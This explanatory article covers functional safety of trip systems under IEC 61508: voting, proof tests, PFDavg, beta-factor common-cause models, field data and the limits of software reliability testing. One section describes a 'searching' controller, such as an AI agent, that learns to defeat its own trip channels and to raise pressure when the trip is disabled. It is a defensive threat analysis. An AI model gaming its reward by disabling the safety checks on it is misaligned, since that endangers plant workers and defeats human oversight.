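# Random, systematic and adversarial failure in functional safety

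## Trip systems and the three ways they can fail

Functional safety is the engineering of automatic systems that bring dangerous equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong. HSE's *Functional safety*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes it as the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on such systems working correctly. These systems include the emergency shutdown of an oil platform, the automatic stop on a train, and the interlock that halts a machine tool when someone opens its guard. The process industries call such a system a safety instrumented system, but the plainer name is trip system, because it trips (shuts down) the equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the basic standard for all of them, IEC 61508.

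A trip system rarely has to act, so a broken one can look exactly like a working one for months. Much of functional safety exists because of this.

### A pressure vessel and its trip

Suppose a compressor feeds gas into a steel vessel in a chemical plant. The vessel normally runs at 8 bar and can safely hold 15 bar. It is the equipment under control (EUC), the plant, machine or system that the safety system is meant to make safe. The term covers the equipment without any added protection.

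An ordinary control system holds the vessel at 8 bar by reading the pressure and moving a control valve on the feed line. It copes with small disturbances, but some are too large or too sudden for it. According to Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), these can come from another system, from an outside event, or from a fault in the control system's own hardware or software. In the vessel's case, the control valve might jam open, or someone might shut the outlet downstream, and the pressure would climb. At 10 bar an alarm would sound, giving an operator a chance to step in. At 12 bar the trip system would have to act. An occasion when the equipment reaches a state that requires the trip system to act is called a demand.

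Three pressure transmitters of the same make and model sit on the vessel. Each converts the pressure into an electric current, from 4 milliamperes at zero pressure to 20 milliamperes at 20 bar, the top of its range. A dedicated computer, the logic solver, compares the three readings with the trip setting of 12 bar. When at least two readings reach that setting, the logic solver cuts the power that holds the shutdown valve open, and a spring closes the valve. This stops the gas feed, so the pressure can't rise further. The vessel is then in its safe state, the condition in which the hazard can no longer develop.

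Engineers deliberately design the system to close the valve by cutting power instead of supplying it, so that a power failure closes the valve too. They call such a design fail-safe. Not every machine is safe when it stops. As Lundteigen notes, an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport, and a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving.

The pressures in this example are only illustrative, but the layout is common. *Case studies*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, uses nearly the same layout to protect equipment against pressure surges, but with two valves instead of one. IEC (2022), an overview of the IEC's own standard, specifies the trip on a similar vessel. A valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and the function must cut the risk by a factor of 150. That valve lets pressure out, whereas the valve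 in the running example stops it coming in. A usable specification has to state the action, the threshold, the time allowed and the reliability.

A trip channel is one complete path from sensor through logic to actuator that can shut the equipment down. The vessel has three, each with its own transmitter, but they all share one logic solver and one valve. Textbooks often use "channel" more narrowly, for a single transmitter or valve, but whether the vessel stops depends on the complete path.

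### Voting, proof tests and the SIL scale

Requiring two out of three transmitters to signal a trip is a compromise between missing real trips and causing false ones. A single transmitter leaves the vessel unprotected as soon as it sticks at a normal reading. If there are two and either can trip the vessel, one can stick without harm, but a false signal from either shuts down the plant. Requiring both to signal prevents these false trips, but one stuck transmitter then blocks the shutdown again. With two out of three, the vessel still trips if one transmitter sticks and keeps running if one gives a false signal.

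Engineers write this as 2oo3, a case of MooN voting, in which a system of N channels trips when at least M of them call for it. The single transmitter is 1oo1, and the two pairs are 1oo2 and 2oo2. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give the number of channels that can fail in each arrangement without preventing a trip: none for 1oo1 and 2oo2, one for 1oo2 and 2oo3, and two for 1oo3. By this measure, 2oo3 is no better than 1oo2 at avoiding missed trips, and it uses an extra transmitter. AIChE's *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors Using the Mid-Value* (2021), a conference poster for chemical engineers, recounts that plants moved to 2oo3 to get rid of spurious trips. In a student exercise on a reactor with the same transmitter arrangement, NTNU notes that an unplanned shutdown can itself lead to a dangerous situation.

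Voting among transmitters does not protect against failure of the parts they share. If the vessel's only shutdown valve has seized open, the trip fails even when all three transmitters read correctly.

The remaining problem is silent failure. Modern transmitters test themselves, and one that detects an internal fault can drive its output outside the valid range so that the logic solver can identify the reading as invalid. The troublesome failures leave the output at a believable value. A guide to choosing sensors in the engineering magazine CEP (2015), by three employees of the instrument maker Emerson, calls these on-scale failures because the current still lies between 4 and 20 milliamperes. When the self-test misses one, the result is a dangerous undetected failure, which disables the trip and stays hidden until a test reveals it or the trip fails to respond to a demand.

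Plants therefore run proof tests, which are periodic tests meant to reveal hidden dangerous failures. Once a year, for example, a technician might isolate each transmitter in turn, pressurize it to 12 bar and check that the logic solver registers a vote to trip. At some point someone also has to test that the shutdown valve closes. Anything broken is repaired. After each test, the probability of a hidden failure rises again with time, so engineers use the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), which is the probability that the trip system fails when needed, averaged over the time between tests.

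A PFDavg of 0.005 means that the trip may fail no more than once in 200 demands (Lundteigen 2026, *Functional Safety*). If the vessel produces one demand a year, the trip fails to stop the pressure rise about once in 200 years. Vatn (2022) notes in the lecture summary *TPK4120* that, despite its name, the figure is the probability that the trip is out of action at a given moment, whether or not a demand occurs then. The 200-year estimate therefore assumes that demands arrive independently of whether the trip is working. This is usually a reasonable assumption for a jammed control valve and a worn transmitter.

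IEC 61508 sorts the required reliability of safety functions into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL applies to a whole function, such as "close the feed at 12 bar", not to a single transmitter.

| Level | PFDavg | Failures the band allows | Where it is typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | one in 10 to one in 100 demands | process shutdown |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | one in 100 to one in 1,000 demands | process shutdown |
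| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 demands | last-in-line protection, such as isolating an oil well |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 demands | railway signalling |

These bands apply to functions with at most about one demand a year. For functions with more frequent demands, and for those that work continuously, such as railway signalling, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

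The vessel's trip, at 0.005, falls in SIL 2. Meeting a level also requires following rules for hardware layout, software, working procedures and staff competence, which get stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4. According to Lundteigen, one reason for these added rules is that the calculated probability does not take every type of failure into account.

### One transmitter, three failures

Suppose the pressure in the vessel has reached 12 bar and one of the transmitters reports a lower value. The logic solver receives a plausible value and counts no vote to trip from that transmitter. This can happen in at least three different ways.

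In the simplest case, the transmitter has worn out. Years of heat and vibration have damaged its electronics, and its output has frozen at the current that stands for 8 bar. This is a random hardware failure, which results from physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time. A manufacturer can still estimate how many transmitters in a large population will fail, so engineers assess this kind of failure by its rate, which data sheets give in failures per billion hours. Voting works well here because the other two transmitters have aged separately and are probably still sound, and two votes are enough. The annual proof test finds the frozen transmitter, and replacing it with a new one of the same model fixes the problem.

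Now suppose that nothing has worn out, but the engineer who specified the transmitters chose a range of 0 to 10 bar instead of 0 to 20. The readings are accurate at 8 bar and stay accurate through years of normal running. Above 10 bar, the output stays at the top of its scale, so no transmitter will ever read 12 bar. This is a systematic failure, which means that it follows deterministically from a cause, here a mistake in the specification, and that only a change to the design, the process or the procedures can remove it. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, lists the incorrect selection of components among the faults present before a system goes into service.

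Voting does not protect against the wrong range, because the three transmitters came from one order and all stop at 10 bar, so they fail together at every demand. Replacing one with a new unit of the same model does not remove the fault. The proof test may also miss it. A technician who checks each transmitter over its own range, from 0 to 10 bar, will find nothing wrong, while one who pumps it to 12 bar and waits for the vote will find the fault on the first day. The design might still avoid this failure if someone has programmed the logic solver to treat a signal stuck at the top of its scale as a fault. Lundteigen and Rausand say a specification should settle both the pressure range that counts as a demand and the response to out-of-range signals. A failure rate is of little use here, because the trip works at every demand or at none, depending on what someone wrote on a data sheet. The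 question is therefore how well people designed the system and checked their work.

In the last case, the transmitters are sound and have the right range. While the vessel is at 8 bar, somebody closes the small isolation valve between the vessel and one transmitter. The trapped gas stays at 8 bar, so the transmitter keeps reading 8 bar whatever the pressure in the vessel. An attacker with access to the plant's network might get the same result by changing the transmitter's settings so that it sends the signal for 8 bar when the pressure is 12 bar. This is an adversarial failure, a class that IEC 61508 does not include. An agent causes a trip channel to fail in a particular way because that failure defeats the trip.

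Under 2oo3 voting, the agent needs two false readings to disable the trip. Redundancy calculations give a second failure a low probability because wear in one transmitter doesn't usually cause wear in the next. But the second isolation valve is within arm's reach of the first, and anyone who understands the voting will close both. A proof test finds them closed only if they are still closed when the technician arrives. Records from a thousand similar vessels can't supply a rate either, because the event depends on whether any agent has a use for a disabled trip and what access it has. The assessment therefore has to establish which weaknesses exist and which of them the agent can reach.

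The lack of locks on the isolation valves is partly a design fault, and adding them is a good idea. But an unlocked valve can sit on a vessel for thirty years and do no harm when only an occasional slip would close it wrongly. If an agent wants to disable the trip, the same valve makes failure almost certain. Locking the valve doesn't remove the threat in the way that correcting the mistaken range does, because the agent will move on to the next weakness.

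### Intruders, insiders and the controlled system

The obvious adversary is a person. An outsider must first get over the fence or into the network. An insider, such as a technician with the configuration password, already has access and may know the date of the next proof test. The two call for different precautions, but both are separate from the vessel, which they may attack or use to hurt someone, and the plant can run normally with both locked out.

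The other possible adversary is the controlled system itself. Risk analysis under IEC 61508 covers the equipment together with its control system, which here means the steel vessel and the software that runs it. The vessel doesn't look for weaknesses, and neither does a program that holds 8 bar by a fixed rule. But suppose the plant installs a controller that tries different ways of running the vessel and keeps whichever yields the most product. Every trip stops production for hours. If some sequence of valve movements leaves the transmitters reading low, or if the network lets the controller change their settings, then runs that use the weakness will score better than runs that don't, and the controller will tend to settle on using it, even if nobody intended that. A controlled system that explores its surroundings and can find and use weaknesses in its own trip channels is a searching system.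 Most of the recent concern about such systems has been about AI agents that run equipment or software.

Separation ought to prevent this. CEP says the control system and the trip system should share no components, but concedes that in practice they sometimes do. According to AIChE, some plants use the same three sensors for both jobs, with the control system using the middle reading and the trip taking a 2oo3 vote on all three. Sharing sensors raises the question of how much risk reduction remains when transmitters wear, and it also gives a searching system a path to the trip.

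Even with completely separate wiring, the trip and the controller are still linked, because the transmitters measure the pressure that the controller sets. A searching system also cannot be locked out like an intruder without stopping the plant. It is also a source of demands on the trip. The 200-year figure depends on the assumption that demands arrive independently of the trip's state, but a searching system may come to raise the pressure specifically when the trip is not working.

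Reliability engineers use failure rates, voting, proof tests, disciplined design processes and differently designed channels. Which of these still justify confidence in a trip when the equipment it is meant to stop is searching for a way around it?

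## From the 1950s: putting a probability on hardware failure

Failure rates came first, from work on military electronics. In the early 1950s radar sets and aircraft radios ran on vacuum tubes, often hundreds of them, and tubes kept burning out. The US Department of Defense set up an advisory group on the problem in 1952. Its 1957 report treated reliability as something that a buyer could specify in numbers and a supplier could demonstrate by test. Engineers pooled the records of thousands of similar parts and counted failures per hour of operation. This rate often stayed roughly constant after the defective parts had failed and before the rest began to wear out. Engineers could not predict which tube would fail next, but they could assign a constant rate to each type of part and add up the rates for all the parts to get a usable forecast for the whole set.

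Designers of early nuclear reactors needed to forecast failures that could go unnoticed. A radio goes quiet when it fails, but a failed shutdown channel gives no such sign, so the useful figure is the probability that the channel has already failed when it is needed. The designers also fitted several channels and let them vote, so they had to calculate the probability that enough channels had failed at once to prevent a shutdown. The calculation is short, and engineers still use it to place a trip in a safety integrity level (SIL) band.

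### One channel

If one transmitter on the pressure vessel suffers dangerous undetected failures at a rate λ of one per million hours, it fails this way about once in 114 years. This is a plausible rate for a good instrument. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a field study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports 44 such failures in about 32 million operating hours of pressure transmitters, or 1.4 per million hours. The time between proof tests, τ, is one year here, or 8,760 hours.

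The transmitter starts the year in working order. With a constant failure rate, the chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt as long as λt is small. The probability of a hidden failure therefore climbs in an almost straight line, from zero just after one test to λτ, or 0.0088, just before the next. The average height of such a line is half its final height:

PFDavg = λτ / 2 = 0.0044

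Lundteigen and Rausand note in their NTNU lecture slides on reliability block diagrams, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, that the same number is the average fraction of time the channel is out of action. For this transmitter, that is an average of 38 hours a year. The actual downtime is zero in nearly every year and several months about once a century.

The exponential formula holds only if the failure rate is constant, so that a ten-year-old transmitter is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. The rate is also an average over a population, and it can differ widely between plants. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, SINTEF's handbook of failure rates (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), gives a rate of 2.3 dangerous undetected failures per million hours for shutdown valves, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 2.6. The rates for individual facilities range from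 1.1 to 6.9. The narrow interval describes the pooled valves of all the facilities, and an engineer who applies the pooled rate to one plant could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The line drops back to zero each year only if the proof test reveals every hidden fault and the repair leaves the transmitter as good as new. Suppose the test finds 90 percent of the faults and the rest remain until the plant replaces the transmitter after ten years. The average becomes 0.9 × λτ/2 + 0.1 × λ(10τ)/2, or 0.0083, almost double the first result. The 10 percent of faults that the test misses contribute more to this average than the 90 percent it finds. IEC 61508 provides for this correction, and the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of workshop slides from a cross-industry group, applies it to three voting pressure transmitters. A test that catches 90 percent of faults raises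 their PFDavg from 0.00034 to 0.00068.

Some faults go undetected however often the equipment is tested. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, give the example of a fire detector mounted in the wrong place, which will respond to test smoke every time but miss the fire. Hauge and colleagues found a similar case on an offshore installation, where ten emergency shutdown valves closed properly at normal pipeline pressure but not at low pressure, when they had to close. Repairs can also be imperfect. Maintenance crews sometimes opened and closed a slow valve repeatedly until it met its closing time, then returned it to service without fixing the cause.

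The 200-year estimate for the vessel also assumes that demands do not depend on the state of the channel, which is easy to miss because no symbol in the formula represents it. If every demand on the vessel fell in the last month before the proof test, the same transmitter would fail on a fraction 0.0084 of them instead of 0.0044. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore reserve the measure for functions that work independently of the equipment's control system.

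### Two channels, then three

With two transmitters in a 1oo2 arrangement, the trip fails only if both have failed. If the failures are independent, the chance of this at time t is (λt)². Averaged over the year, it is:

PFDavg (1oo2) = (λτ)² / 3 = 0.000026

This is somewhat more than 0.000019, the square of the single-channel figure. The technician tests both transmitters on the same day, so the risk is low for both in January and high for both in December. The months when both risks are high raise the average of their product above the product of their averages.

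A 2oo3 group fails when any two of its three transmitters have failed. There are three such pairs, and each contributes as much as a 1oo2 group:

PFDavg (2oo3) = 3 × (λτ)² / 3 = (λτ)² = 0.000077

Protecting against false trips makes the average probability of failure on demand three times that of 1oo2, but it is still 57 times lower than with one transmitter. Average downtime falls from 38 hours a year to about 40 minutes. Taken by themselves, the transmitters would now fall in the SIL 4 band.

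The vessel's trip as a whole would not. An engineer calculates its PFDavg by adding the figures for the transmitters, the logic solver and the valve, again assuming that they fail independently. A single shutdown valve with the 2021 handbook's failure rate of 2.3 per million hours, tested every six months, contributes 0.005, which is the entire figure assumed earlier for the vessel's trip. The SIL bands in the rest of this example therefore show only what the transmitter group would allow if the rest of the trip never failed.

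The formulas for groups also ignore repair time. This does no harm if the plant stops during the repair or if the repair takes a few hours. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect of a month-long repair on a 1oo2 pair with the same failure rate and test interval as here. If the crew isolates only the failed channel, the repair adds 0.000037 to the PFDavg. If the crew disconnects both channels and the plant keeps running, the repair adds 0.0015, more than fifty times the contribution of hidden failures. Plants also don't always repair known failures promptly. Hauge and colleagues found several faults that went unrepaired for weeks after self-tests had reported them.

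Those are corrections, but the whole argument for redundancy depends on independence, since the gain from 0.0044 to 0.000077 comes from multiplying one small probability by another. Multiplication is correct only if the failure of one transmitter doesn't change the probability that its neighbours have failed. Three transmitters of the same model on one vessel, bought in one order and calibrated by the same person on the same morning, have so much in common that their failures may not be independent.

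### The beta factor

A common-cause failure is the failure of several channels from a shared cause. Reliability engineers separate the root cause, such as a mistake in a calibration procedure, from the coupling factor that spreads it, such as one technician using that procedure on every transmitter on the vessel. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a row of flame detectors in an area open to sea spray. Their shared location is a coupling factor. It causes no failure by itself, but spray that damages one detector may well damage them all.

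The nuclear industry took up the problem first, and in the 1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the American reactor company General Atomic, proposed the simplest model of it that has lasted. A fraction β of each channel's failures, the beta factor, comes from causes that take out all the channels together. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, strikes one channel at a time. On a block diagram the shared causes appear as one more component, an imaginary one, that sits in series with the redundant group and fails at the rate βλ. For the three transmitters this gives:

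PFDavg (2oo3) = ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ / 2

A modest β has such a large effect because the first term is the square of a small number and the second is not. With β at 10 percent, the total is 0.0005, more than six times the figure for independent failures. An exercise in Lundteigen and Rausand's slides uses the same rate and the same yearly test, and in its answer shared causes make up about 87 percent of the total.

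Adding more transmitters barely helps. In a 1oo3 group, coinciding independent failures contribute only (λτ)³/4, or about 0.0000002, to PFDavg, but the common-cause term stays at 0.00044. In Fleming's model, any number of identical channels can improve on a single one by at most a factor of 1/β, which is ten here.

So everything depends on β, and β is hard to know. A method from 1987, named after its author Humphreys, scores eight features of design, operation and environment and arrives at anything from 0.01 to 30 percent. IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, training and maintenance procedures. The answers yield a β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves, and between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic solvers. Hauge and colleagues complain that the checklist barely responds to improvements. An engineer can separate the channels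 better and see no change in the β that comes out. According to the 61508 Association, many engineers don't get that far and simply take the most cautious value. (For identical software modules that do the same job there is less to debate. Analysts typically set β to 1, as VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, explains, because a software fault in one copy is in all of them.)

Fleming's model is also known to be crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables either one channel or all of them, so it cannot represent real causes that disable just two or three channels in a group of four. To address this, the PDS method, which SINTEF developed with the Norwegian oil industry, redefines β as the probability that, when one particular channel fails, another particular channel fails from the same cause. A correction factor then adjusts β for the voting arrangement.

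The factor for 2oo3 is 2.0, which can be derived by counting pairs of channels. Three channels form three pairs, and losing any pair disables the trip. Adding the pairs gives a factor of 3, but this counts a cause that disables all three channels three times instead of once. The method's factor for 1oo3 is 0.5, which amounts to assuming that when a shared cause disables a given pair, it also disables the third channel half the time. Subtracting the two extra counts gives 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.0. IEC 61508 has had a similar table since its 2010 edition, with a factor of 1.5 for 2oo3.

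### Twelve thousand maintenance notifications

For decades the oil industry took its beta factors from expert judgement and nuclear data. In the SINTEF study, Hauge and colleagues set out to base them on counts instead. They reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications, the short reports technicians file when they find something wrong, from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, offshore and onshore. The notifications covered three to four years at each site.

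For each installation, SINTEF's researchers spent three to five days with the operator's specialists in automation, mechanics and process engineering, and with someone who could search the maintenance database. They went through the notifications one at a time and classified each as a safe failure, a dangerous failure that the equipment had reported automatically, a dangerous undetected failure, or irrelevant. Then they looked for dangerous undetected failures that had the same root cause and affected similar equipment. They counted these as a common-cause event only if the failures were discovered in the same test or at the same moment in operation.

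| Equipment | Units | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in common-cause events | β before | β suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire dampers | 458 | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |

The suggested values were more than double the old ones in every row. Hauge and colleagues concluded that earlier calculations for redundant trips had probably been too optimistic. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* (2016), a journal article on the same research, also reports higher values than many data sources. Little operating data from the industry had ever supported the old 6 percent, so the increase does not mean that transmitters had become worse.

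The new 15 percent also rests partly on judgement. Pressure transmitters make up about half of the transmitters in the study. Of their 44 dangerous undetected failures, 13 belonged to common-cause events, so a simple ratio gives a β of 30 percent. That ratio is too high because one event with many failures weighs heavily in it, and because it includes transmitters that failed together without belonging to the same voting group. If each event counts as the loss of only two transmitters, the estimate falls to 21 percent. A third formula, which allows for the size of the group, gives 19 percent, but the records didn't show which transmitters voted together, so the researchers assumed a group size from the largest event they had seen. They then used their judgement to set β at 15 percent for pressure, level, temperature and flow transmitters alike.

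The whole study recorded only four common-cause events among pressure transmitters, so a single incident at one plant would change the estimate. Estimates also varied widely between installations. For shutdown valves, which had the most data, the estimated β ranged from 5 percent at one installation to 40 percent at another, and some installations had no common-cause events for certain kinds of equipment. The counting rules excluded failures that shared a cause but surfaced in different tests, and many notifications gave no cause, so some shared causes must have gone uncounted. The direction of the change is better supported than the exact values, especially for any single plant.

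### The three transmitters again

The table below gives the PFDavg of the vessel's transmitters for the old and new β, each with no correction factor, with IEC's factor of 1.5 and with the PDS method's factor of 2.0. If all failures were independent, the PFDavg would be 0.000077.

| β | No factor | Factor 1.5 (IEC) | Factor 2.0 (PDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.00033 | 0.00046 | 0.00059 |
| 15% | 0.00071 | 0.00104 | 0.00137 |

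SINTEF's values of β are meant for the PDS definition, so the last column is the consistent one to use. In that column, the result rises from about 0.0006 to about 0.0014, from the SIL 3 band into SIL 2, although the transmitters, the voting and the yearly test are unchanged. With IEC's factor, the result also moves just into SIL 2, and without any factor it stays in SIL 3.

With a failure probability of 0.0014, two-out-of-three voting is only about three times better than a single transmitter, whereas the calculation that assumed independent failures gave an improvement of 57 times. Shared causes account for 96 percent of the 0.0014, and coincidental failures of two transmitters account for the other 4 percent.

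The group's drop from SIL 3 to SIL 2 is less certain than the dominance of shared causes. With the PDS factor, the group leaves SIL 3 once β passes about 11 percent, and SINTEF has since lowered at least one of its β values. The 2021 handbook by Ottermo and colleagues draws its data as a whole from 54 facilities and some 30,000 notifications and work orders. It takes its updated beta factors from the 2015 field study but gives shutdown valves 8 percent instead of 12. The same proportional cut would bring β for transmitters to 10 percent and the example to 0.00094, just inside SIL 3, though shared causes would still make up 93 percent of that figure.

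Shared causes can also account for most of the failure probability of a complete trip. The 61508 Association gives an example with three transmitters, a redundant logic solver and two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. The trip's PFDavg is 0.0013, and by the Association's formula roughly 70 percent of that comes from shared causes in the two valves.

Nobody in the Norwegian records was trying to defeat a trip. Nineteen shutdown valves closed too slowly because of poorly designed hydraulic connections, and eleven more were fail-open valves installed where fail-closed valves were needed. Of the thirteen pressure transmitters that failed together, at least eight were physically sound but gave wrong readings because of what people had done to them. Five of these had the wrong calibration, and on the other three someone had set the measuring range the opposite way round from what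 the plant intended. Of the remaining five transmitters, three had clogged tubing and two failed for reasons that no one established.

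## From the 1980s: why IEC 61508 treats design faults by process

When engineers built trips from relays, they could hope to find every design mistake before start-up, because one person can completely check a circuit with a few dozen contacts. After that, their main worry was wear, which caused failures at a rate they could estimate. From the 1980s, plants replaced relays with programmable controllers. The software in these controllers didn't wear out, but it was often too long for anyone to check completely.

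*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protecting particle accelerators, describes how engineers used to argue that a system was safe. They assumed, often without saying so, that a reliable system was a safe one, and they calculated its reliability by combining the random failure rates of its components. A program has no parts that degrade, so all its faults are design faults, which this calculation leaves out even though they can make the program fail.

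Carrone's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. Two identical units measured the rocket's movements, one active and one on standby in case the first broke. Both ran software reused from the Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements. Less than 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the software failed to convert a number that was too large to fit into 16 bits. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later. The steering computer processed the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. No part had worn out, and the standby unit gave no protection because it contained the same fault.

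In mechanical design, engineers can allow for what they don't know by adding a margin. A spring that can close a valve against twice the expected pressure will also close it against the expected pressure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this doesn't carry over to programs because a program's output can jump when its input barely changes. Software that handles 11.9 bar and 12.1 bar correctly may still fail at 12.0. They also reject the advice to build the system in hardware instead, because hardware that performs an equally complicated function will have design faults too, and the usual hardware calculations leave them out.

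### Thirty-four incidents

Britain's HSE studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced each to the phase of the system's life in which its primary cause arose. It published the analysis in a 1995 booklet and left it unchanged in the second edition, *Out of control* (2003). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade-press report, gives the share of incidents for each phase. The last column converts these shares into numbers of incidents.

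| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and design together account for about three-fifths, so most of these systems were defective before anyone switched them on. The vessel's transmitters with the wrong range would belong in the top row.

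The sample is small, and HSE compiled it to show engineers that they could have prevented obvious defects, so the shares are not reliable estimates for industry as a whole. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share for specification could lie between about 30 and 60 percent. The scheme also has no separate row for parts that wore out, so it can't be used to compare the numbers of systematic and random failures. Still, many of the incidents began with a wrong or missing requirement, which more reliable components would not have corrected.

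### Forty-six thousand demands

An obvious response is to measure the software's reliability. A tester could test the trip software on a long series of simulated pressure rises and use the fraction of tests it fails like any other probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the software fails on a fraction p of demands, and each test demand is an independent, random sample of the demands it will meet in service. The chance that it handles n of them in a row without failing is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 99 percent confidence that p is below 0.0001, the tester needs a run so long that software with p = 0.0001 would survive it only 1 percent of the time:

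(1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.01

n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,050

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the rounded figure of 46,000. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out the requirement for each SIL:

| To show p below | Upper limit of | Demands without failure, 95% confidence | Demands without failure, 99% confidence |
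|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 30 | 46 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 300 | 460 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The vessel produces one demand a year, so 46,000 demands would take 46,000 years of operation. A test rig that simulates one pressure rise a minute would complete them in 32 days. The number of tests is therefore not prohibitive in itself for trip systems.

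Even software ten times better than the target, with a true failure probability of 0.00001, has a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 46,000 demands and so not passing the test. Programmers would then correct the fault, but the correction might introduce a worse one. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat the corrected program as new and restart the count from zero.

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows how far the other kinds of evidence go. Its main protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code and was originally required to have a failure probability of 0.0001. According to Littlewood, the assessors had evidence from the development process, intensive testing and an unusually large automated analysis of the code, although some of the more complex parts could not be analysed. The tests didn't represent the demands that the reactor would produce, so they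 couldn't be used to estimate a failure probability. The experts agreed that the evidence supported 0.001 but not 0.0001. A reassessment of the safety case for the whole plant found that 0.001 was enough. Researchers ran a statistical test on the scale of 46,000 demands only after licensing.

Representative test demands are difficult to produce. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of test demands must be identical to the one in service, and they explain that a close resemblance isn't enough. Some control software has a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its protective function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the records of past operation won't contain that combination. If a new plant occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new inputs otherwise match.

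The test must also detect every failure, and the software must start each demand from the same internal state or behave as if it did. Hidden dependencies can also invalidate the result. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developer was sure that the software did not use GPS signals, but it soon stopped working when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

### When the requirement is one in a billion

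Reliability is far harder to demonstrate by testing for functions that work continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1991) consider a system that may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculate that a tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Their 1993 journal paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also concludes that statistical methods can't quantify the reliability of such software.

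Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a different argument in the same year. If all an observer knows about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for at least another t hours without failing is one half. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion hours without failure. A requirement this strict has a practical purpose, since even at a billionth per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

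Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to see whether a tester could save time by extrapolating from the way a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. The program's first version failed on 98 percent of inputs, and its sixth on fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend held, the program would reach the required reliability once programmers had removed about 17 bugs. Finding the last of them would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at a thousand times operating speed. The remaining bugs are hard to find because they rarely cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running.

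The 1993 limits are therefore much tighter for an aircraft's flight controls than for a pressure trip. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, the highest level of continuous function in IEC 61508 needs 460 million hours without failure, or about 52,000 years, while a SIL 2 trip needs 460 simulated demands.

### The definitions in Part 4

The first edition of IEC 61508 appeared between 1998 and 2000. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, recalls that its approach was new at the time. Engineers were to quantify risk and reduce it until it was acceptable, instead of trying to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong. Software's contribution to the risk was hard to quantify, so the committee defined two classes of failure and required a failure probability for only one of them.

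In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2018) quotes both definitions from the 2010 edition. Clause 3.6.5 of Part 4 defines a random hardware failure as one "occurring at a random time" and resulting from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". According to a note, such failures occur at a predictable rate because there are many degradation mechanisms and small manufacturing differences make components fail after different times.

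Clause 3.6.6 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by modifying, for example, the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. According to a note, simulating the cause can trigger the failure.

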